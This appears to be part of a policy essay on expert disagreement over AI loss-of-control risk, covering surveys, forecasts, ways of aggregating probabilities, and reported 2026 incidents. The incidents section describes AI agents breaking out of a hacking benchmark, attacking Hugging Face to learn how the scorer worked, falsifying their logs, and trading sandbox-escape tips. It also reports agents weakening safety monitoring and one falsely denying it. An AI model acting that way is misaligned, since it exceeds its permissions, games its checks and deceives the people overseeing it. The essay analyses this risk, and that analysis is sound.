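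Chinese scientists have also stressed this danger. In 2024 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, his colleague and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Xue has chaired the expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so his co-authorship is some evidence that the argument has reached officials in Beijing.

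The main reply comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish alignment from control. Alignment means training a system to behave as people want. Control means surrounding it with monitoring, restricted permissions and other security measures that work even if alignment has failed. They think an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They also expect trouble to appear gradually. They point out that misbehaving agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, so society has a chance to respond.

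Their essay also includes probably the most significant change of mind by any of the sceptics named here. They admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them. Much of their earlier reassurance had depended on ordinary institutions behaving sensibly. They now describe control as an unsolved problem and say it will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it, though they remain cautiously optimistic that this can happen.

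The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects even this conditional optimism, disputing the claim that control without alignment is enough. In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* team argues that outside controls help with weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman. It is hard to see what test could settle this in advance. Success in containing today's agents is some evidence that the next generation can be contained, but that evidence weakens as systems become much cleverer than the people guarding them.

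### How the answers multiply

Suppose two experts each estimate the probability of the first step, of the second given the first, and of the third given the first two, then multiply the three probabilities.

| Step | Worried expert | Sceptical expert | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems become capable enough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Capable systems act against human intentions | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
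| People give them an opening and fail to stop them | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| All three | 27% | 0.25% | 108 |

Neither expert holds an outlandish view on any single step, but their overall estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Even the sceptic thinks there is about a 50% chance of dangerous capabilities and a 10% chance that safeguards would fail.

Some cruxes also account for much more of the gap than others. If the sceptic accepted the worried expert's figure for capability, the overall estimate would rise only from 0.25% to 0.45%. Accepting the figure for deployment instead would raise it to 1.5%, and accepting the figure for propensity would raise it to 2.5%. Rapid progress in AI therefore may not bring the two much closer together, because it bears mainly on capability, where they already nearly agree.

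Katzke and Futerman's example puts the risk of waiting at 20%. Compared with that figure, the worried expert's estimate would lead a state to hold back and the sceptic's would lead it to build. A state that started with the sceptic's estimate would have to adopt the worried expert's figures for all three steps before it held back, because adopting any two still gives at most 15%. A state that started with the worried expert's estimate would build after adopting just one of the sceptic's figures. With these numbers, it is much easier to argue a government out of restraint than into it. The result depends on the 20%, and a state that thought waiting was less dangerous would be easier to persuade to hold back.

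Multiplying these probabilities can mislead. Yudkowsky has warned that splitting an event into stages tends to produce estimates that are too low, because people rarely give the later stages high enough probabilities once they have assumed the earlier ones. The stages also affect one another, since a more capable system would be harder to stop. And the table represents loss of control as a single attempt, whereas many companies will run many systems for years.

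In *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy applied the method to a real dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. They divided it into three questions: whether people could evaluate an AI's values, whether people could give it good ones, and whether it could develop good ones itself. The two men's differences on these questions had a large effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe. They also mattered for policy, because how tightly people should confine an AI depended on the balance between the first two.

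Experts' answers on the separate cruxes also tend to be correlated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of belief in a small survey. Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to say that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. This correlation makes extreme overall risk estimates more common, because fewer experts are pessimistic on one crux and optimistic on another.

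Some published estimates are too far apart for moderate differences to explain. In 2023 Ng put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about one in ten million over a century, and his position has barely changed since, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). If extinction required three equally likely steps, each would need a chance of about one in 215 to produce Ng's figure. The comparison is a little unfair to Ng because extinction requires more than a loss of control, but an estimate that low still implies that at least one step is close to impossible.

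### Speculation or an immature field

A government could conclude from all this that the danger is speculative, which could mean either that nobody has observed a full loss of control or that one is unlikely. The first is true, but the second does not follow from it. Ng calls the warnings "much more science fiction than science", and Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay treated some risks as speculative and gave them lower priority. The *AI 2027* team objects to both.

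Parts of the dispute are plainly about facts rather than science fiction, and new evidence has changed some of the forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views on how fast AI would improve at hacking and how carefully companies would behave, and *AI 2027* changed its dates. Whether people could control a system far more intelligent than themselves is more speculative, but a confident answer that they could is as speculative as one that they couldn't.

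Yudkowsky and Soares take the disagreement as evidence that the field is immature. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine will behave. In most fields, immaturity offers some protection. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not build a nuclear bomb, but AI companies can build systems they do not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a world in which physicists could grow ever larger bombs without knowing how they worked, and in which most of the leading scientists warned of radiation while the rest laughed at them.

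The analogy is effective, but it rests on the assumption that the devices are explosives, which the sceptics deny. The field's immaturity does not show which side is right, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. It should weaken confidence in high estimates as well as low ones. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hinton's personal assessment that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, but a field that cannot predict how its own machines will behave cannot support that estimate any better than one in ten million.

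Still, the second interpretation fits the evidence better. Field found that many experts did not know the basic concepts of AI safety and that the least worried were the least familiar with them, while safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with parts of ordinary machine learning. This does not show that learning the concepts causes worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. But a discipline whose members lack a common vocabulary is not ready to give guarantees. LeCun's comparison with aviation also supports the second interpretation. Passengers trust jets because engineers can explain in some detail how and how often jets fail, and nobody can yet do that for advanced AI.

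The disagreement gives governments good reason to distrust anyone who promises that AI will remain under control, but much less reason to believe that control will be lost. That distrust is enough to justify restraint for people who think developers should first have to prove AI safe, though not for those who think critics should first have to prove it dangerous. No experiment can decide who should bear the burden of proof.

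### Facts and remedies

Experts who agree that AI could escape human control often disagree about what to do, including whether to keep developing it. Hinton thinks extinction is more likely than not, but says that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Ma reports that Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race altogether. The executives who signed the statement about automated research want the US government to support international work on tools to "pace the frontier", but their companies are still developing AI.

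Some of the sceptics' arguments are also mainly about remedies. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear to obtain rules that would keep out new competitors. That could be true even if the danger were real, and it applies poorly to Hinton and Bengio, who do not run large AI companies. LeCun opposes slowing development partly because he thinks proper standards would make it safer than building jets. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, rejects predictions of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but believes AI poses many real risks and that talk of the end of the world has made them worse. A minister could accept his complaint about priorities without deciding how likely loss of control is.

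People who disagree sharply about the facts can also agree on policy. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both had authors at a workshop in July 2025, before they wrote the joint essay. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and failed to find any. Asterisk lists the proposals the two groups share: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with the expertise to track the industry. They agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for one.

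That last point is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a red line between states. Two governments could help each other watch for it even if one believed LeCun and the other believed Hinton. Unlike the shared proposals, shared-fate deterrence requires governments to give up building superintelligence, and the two groups of researchers have not agreed on that.

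## What surveys and forecasts show about the spread of opinion

Bengio, LeCun, Ng and the other scientists who argue in public are a small part of a field with many thousands of researchers. Several groups have surveyed others in the field or asked them for forecasts. The resulting estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global disaster range from well under 1% to about 50%. They differ partly because people really disagree and partly because the studies covered different people and different disasters.

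### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The group contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The survey asked some respondents to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and each respondent saw at most one.

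| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the most worried respondents say 30% or 90%. High answers pull up the mean, which depends on the size of every answer, because an answer can be at most 5 points below 5% but more than 90 points above it. On the first version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19% or more, even though half answered 5% or less.

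The third version comes closest to loss of control, and its median was 10%, twice the better-known 5% for extinction from AI by any route. Failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Separate random groups answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A government interested in loss of control has more reason to look at the 10% than the 5%, though it should not trust either figure to within a factor of two. Both figures also leave out any loss of control that people survive with their power intact.

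Wording had even larger effects in other parts of the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. Although the questions are similar, the combined forecasts put a 50% chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody has much practice distinguishing a 1% probability from a 0.01% one.

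The respondents have also made at least one large error about AI itself. As a group, they gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Live Science reported in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, that OpenAI had published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. This weakens any low estimate of extinction risk that rested on an expectation of slow progress, though it does not show that the respondents misjudged that risk.

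### The people who did not answer

Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. But 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10%, to more than 90%, if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, and a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the survey alone cannot establish what most AI researchers think.

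Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the sceptic Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Researchers who find the subject frightening might also have avoided the survey, though there is less reason to expect that.

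A survey of a Harvard audience gives some idea of how much self-selection can matter. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke there in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to a version of the first AI Impacts question. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording also differed from that of the AI Impacts question. It told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it offered seven probability bands, five of them above 20%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems and do not present the audience as experts, but they use the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by then more than two years old, as their benchmark for expert opinion.

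Field, whose 2025 survey found two clusters of belief, faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those had been on the same Cambridge fellowship. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, but ten people who largely know one another are not a representative sample of safety researchers.

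The clusters are also loose. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between them exceeded 0.25, a modest threshold, so many respondents probably held some beliefs from each cluster. He also misstates one of his best-known figures when he writes in his abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. Fewer experts were therefore new to the term than the abstract implies, though most could not have explained this concept, which is one of the main arguments for worrying.

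### The MIT Delphi study

A Delphi study surveys the same experts several times, which is meant to reduce misunderstandings. The experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity of those they said they knew about. For each, they estimated the harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

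The study covers loss of control under three headings. The closest match is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 of the experts claimed expertise. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm from it at 9% with precautions, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual (about 17%). The estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities, including the ability to spread by itself, was 21.5% under business as usual, but that heading also covers deliberate misuse. The third heading, the loss of human agency, includes the passive kind of loss, in which people hand over decisions.

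Saeri and colleagues' figure of 17% by 2030 and the AI Impacts median of 5% are barely comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts have become much more alarmed. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as catastrophic, but also $100 billion in damage or a comparable harm to privacy or democracy, so a rogue AI system that caused one very expensive cyberattack would qualify. Their figure is also a mean, which a few high answers can raise.

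The survey format may have raised the estimate further. MIT FutureTech explains on the study's website that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People who are unsure tend to give every level a few points. Even with precautions, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that the format produced some of the result. The drop from 17% to 9% is probably more informative than either number, since the same experts used the same format both times. They seem to think that ordinary precautions would remove nearly half the danger.

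Recruitment was also a problem. The team could track responses to 826 invitations, and 20% of those invited completed the survey. About 110 other participants came through channels that included a public form on which anyone could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may worry more than experts in general, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialise in. The study is also not fully independent of the joint reports. Its co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include Stephen Casper, who co-led the 2026 Singapore text, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology.

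After three rounds, most of the experts expected harm of middling severity, but they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement on some risks, including misalignment, because there is no past record on which to base estimates. By then the experts had read one another's reasons, which presumably cleared up some misunderstandings, so more of the remaining disagreement is likely to be genuine.

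### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared subject experts with superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had members of both groups forecast the same disasters and try to persuade each other. In 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month or two. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026. Both exercises define a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

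| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the tournament, the experts' estimate for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2100 was about six times as high. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it comes from questions that could be settled within a few years. No one has a record of forecasting human catastrophes, and nobody can score the 2100 forecasts until it is too late to use them.

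The LEAP experts' forecast for 2100 depends heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, and the forecast is five times as high. Two officials could therefore accept the same survey and still disagree fivefold because they expect different progress. Combining the two forecasts requires knowing how likely the experts think rapid progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, put that at 23%, but a reader who checked the full report disagreed with this summary and thought the result might have been misreported, which makes the figure an unreliable basis for combining them.

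The panel also has a different mix of experts from the AI Impacts survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 who answered that autumn were computer scientists, while 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. It is not obvious who should count as an expert. A machine-learning researcher knows how the systems work, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments do, which an economist may understand better.

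Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts for smaller disasters, the reverse of their positions on larger ones. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters therefore both think serious accidents are likely, and the harder question is whether one could grow into a catastrophe. Some panellists wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that society will have time to respond.

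The institute's most direct attempt to settle the matter was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Discussion did not close the gap. The concerned group emphasised that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics emphasised that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. New facts about AI may do little to remove this last difference, because it is about what counts as evidence.

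### Researchers in China

Shared-fate deterrence involves two governments, but these studies provide very little evidence about scientists in one of the two countries, China. The Delphi participants in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, but only 17 of the 211 experts whose region appears in the results came from Asia, compared with 167 from North America and Europe. AI Impacts also groups its respondents by continent, and those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did. That result concerns timing rather than danger, and it does not separate China from India, Japan and South Korea.

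These averages don't show whether Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI. They are more informative about American scientists, but don't give a separate figure for them either. Each government therefore has to judge the other's scientists largely by those who sign statements or speak abroad, who are also a self-selected group.

### One set of answers, several messages

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the probability of a disaster, and they reply 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. An adviser could accurately summarise these answers in any of the following ways.

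| Summary | Result | What a minister might hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | The typical expert thinks disaster unlikely |
| Mean | 16% | The odds are about the same as in Russian roulette |
| Range | 0.1% to 80% | The experts have no idea |
| Share who said 10% or more | 4 in 10 | A large minority is seriously worried |

The mean and median of these ten answers are close to those in the AI Impacts survey, and the choice between them could decide policy. A government that put the danger of letting its rival go first at 10% would build if it compared that figure with the median and hold back if it compared it with the mean. Two rivals could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same ten answers, even if both read them correctly.

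There is a reasonable case for both the mean and the median. If the government considers all ten experts equally likely to be right, it should act on the mean. The median makes more sense if it suspects that the extreme answers are careless or strategic. The median also depends much less on who responds, which is a considerable advantage in a survey that most people ignore. If the expert who said 80% declined to take part, the mean would fall from 16% to 9% and the median would stay at 5%.

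The range is the worst summary of the four, because one respondent with an extreme view can set either end of it. The joint reports come close to using it when they state that some experts find loss of control implausible and others think it likely. This wording also suggests that experts fall into two camps, which the AI Impacts data do not show. About 68% of respondents thought machines that outperform people at everything were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Much of the uncertainty that the reports describe as disagreement between experts also exists within individual experts.

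### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks that asking experts for a probability is part of the problem, because a single number cannot distinguish an expert who has strong evidence on both sides from one who has almost none. He proposes two further measures from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not happen, and the difference between plausibility and belief is ignorance.

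He illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. One side certainly has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly have none, so Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. All three answers are correct, and somebody who heard only one of them would know much less about the die.

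A probability alone can leave out much of what an expert believes. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Lohn asks what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 15% chance and another gives it 20%. The remaining 85% and 80% could mean that they don't know what will happen. In that case neither has evidence against catastrophe, and combining them as independent sources gives a Belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The remainders could instead mean that the experts have evidence that catastrophe won't happen. They then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and contradict each other in the remaining 29%. One method, Yager's rule, treats contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 3% + 29%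 = 32%.

The same two answers can therefore support a Belief of 32% or 3%, and a government that asked only for probabilities could not tell which was right. Lohn shows that even the sceptical and concerned groups, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only over how much evidence there was against it. He does not think they meant this, given the reasons they offered, but nobody had asked them the question that would settle it.

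Lohn's practical advice is easy to follow: officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. The arithmetic is less reliable. Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that people have less practice at estimating Belief than probability. The calculation above also treats the two experts as independent, but AI researchers read the same papers and often work together. For experts who share their evidence, he recommends logarithmic pooling, which behaves more like an average. Applied to the ten probabilities in the earlier example, it gives about 5%, the same as the median.

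These measures could also worsen a dispute between rivals. Because so little is known about loss of control, its Belief is likely to be low and its Plausibility high. An official who wanted to race would cite the low Belief, while one who wanted to hold back would cite the high Plausibility. A government weighing the danger of building against the danger of waiting would still need a single number.

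### Agreement about attention

Experts agree much more about whether the risk deserves attention than about how large it is. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, and 54% called the problem of aligning advanced AI with human intentions very important or among the most important in the field. In Field's survey, about 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

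Those respondents' answers were consistent, because someone can think that a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies a great deal of research and also that people who talk of 50% are exaggerating. So a large majority in favour of taking the risk seriously is poor evidence about the probability of catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues found limited support for restraint, even with rivalry set aside. They asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about a rival pulling ahead. Only 35% preferred slower progress, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress.

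## Whether the incidents of 2026 narrowed the dispute

All of these surveys closed before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so none can show whether that summer's incidents changed researchers' minds. If LEAP's panel answers its questions about catastrophe again, the comparison will be the first good measure of any change. For now, the evidence is what individual experts have said and written. It probably overstates the change, because experts who have changed their minds have more reason to publish an essay than those who have not.

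On that evidence, opinion changed most among people who were already worried. Some sceptics softened their views on particular points, but LeCun, the best known of them, did not.

### The incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test in early July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

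The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some joined in even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and a short period, and could redact anything that was not already public. It also withheld the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

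Other companies soon reported similar incidents. Veiga (2026) writes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic disclosed within days that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and that Meta reported a comparable case in early August. METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

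More OpenAI cases came out in September. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes agents that turned a little-used German programmers' wiki into a place to trade answers and tips for escaping sandboxes, leaving about 18,000 posts. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had used at least ten other websites for unauthorised messages. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a repository of shared software, in May. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so.

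### What the counts can show

Reports from ordinary users rose too. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the observatory's total for the year at more than 1,600 by late August. In some incidents, an AI system imitated its user's writing style to give itself permission to act. Most did no significant harm, though a growing share involved more serious deception. Few if any would count as loss of control under the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

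The observatory relies on incidents that people report publicly on X, and its researchers warn that this gives only a partial picture. In July, the Hugging Face story gave users a new reason to look for odd behaviour and post about it. The count also doesn't adjust for how much people use agents. If people gave agents twice as many tasks in July as in June, the number of incidents would have doubled even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same. Serious cases can also surface late, as the RubyGems attack did four months after it happened. A simple count gives one forged approval the same weight as an attack by 700 agents.

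These figures are a useful guide to the kinds of misbehaviour users encounter, but they give sceptics little reason to change their estimates.

### A fulfilled prediction or a failed test

People who already feared a loss of control saw the break-in as an early case of what they had predicted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes it as the first documented sign of the danger, and sets out warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). The METR investigation also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers share that fear, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One of the forum's editors commented that "what was predicted has been observed", but admitted to not having accurately predicted the details, such as agents recruiting others to take risks for the group.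 This matters because a broad prediction is easier to fulfil than a detailed one.

Others blamed the people who ran the test. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Haldar and Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, both object to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as rising and falling "civilizations".

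Several facts support this second reading. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how well the models could hack, and people had also disabled some guardrails in the Anthropic cases. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, so the agents could pass them only by cheating. A commenter on LessWrong cited an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs in the benchmark could not be exploited in the intended way, and wanted companies to stop using the benchmark.

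Although OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models themselves, the barriers around them were still in place. According to Franzen, the agents got through those barriers by finding a previously unknown vulnerability. The later cases are also harder to blame on a reckless test. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were acting on routine instructions. Customers, too, will sometimes give an agent an impossible task without realising it, so a tendency to cheat on such tasks would matter outside the laboratory.

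People who accept the same diagnosis can also draw opposite conclusions from it. LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. In the same week, an OpenAI safety researcher called that lack of understanding one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun's explanation may reduce concern about what AI systems tend to do, but it raises alarm about the competence of the people who are supposed to contain them.

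The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly linked systems will have accidents even when their operators are reasonably careful. If Perrow's theory applies here, better sandboxes would make such break-ins rarer but would not end them.

### The September warnings

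In early September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Veiga, he was one of two former Anthropic safety researchers who complained publicly that week that existential threats were receiving too little attention.

Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.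 He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI largely agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

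Many of the replies were about motives and power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares publicly, and did not want Amodei to set the pace. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took the warning seriously but did not want it to become an excuse to entrench American laboratories. Lawfare drew on the historian Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it, though it did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the breach. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, disagreed. His advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

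These objections, like Ng's complaint that large companies stoke fear, have little bearing on how likely a loss of control is, and they apply poorly to Coxon, who gave up his job. The Financial Times reported that some staff at leading AI companies and the AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun blames such fears on effective altruism, a philosophical movement he considers "super toxic". The staff's distress is good evidence that their fears are sincere, but not that the fears are justified.

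### Who changed their minds

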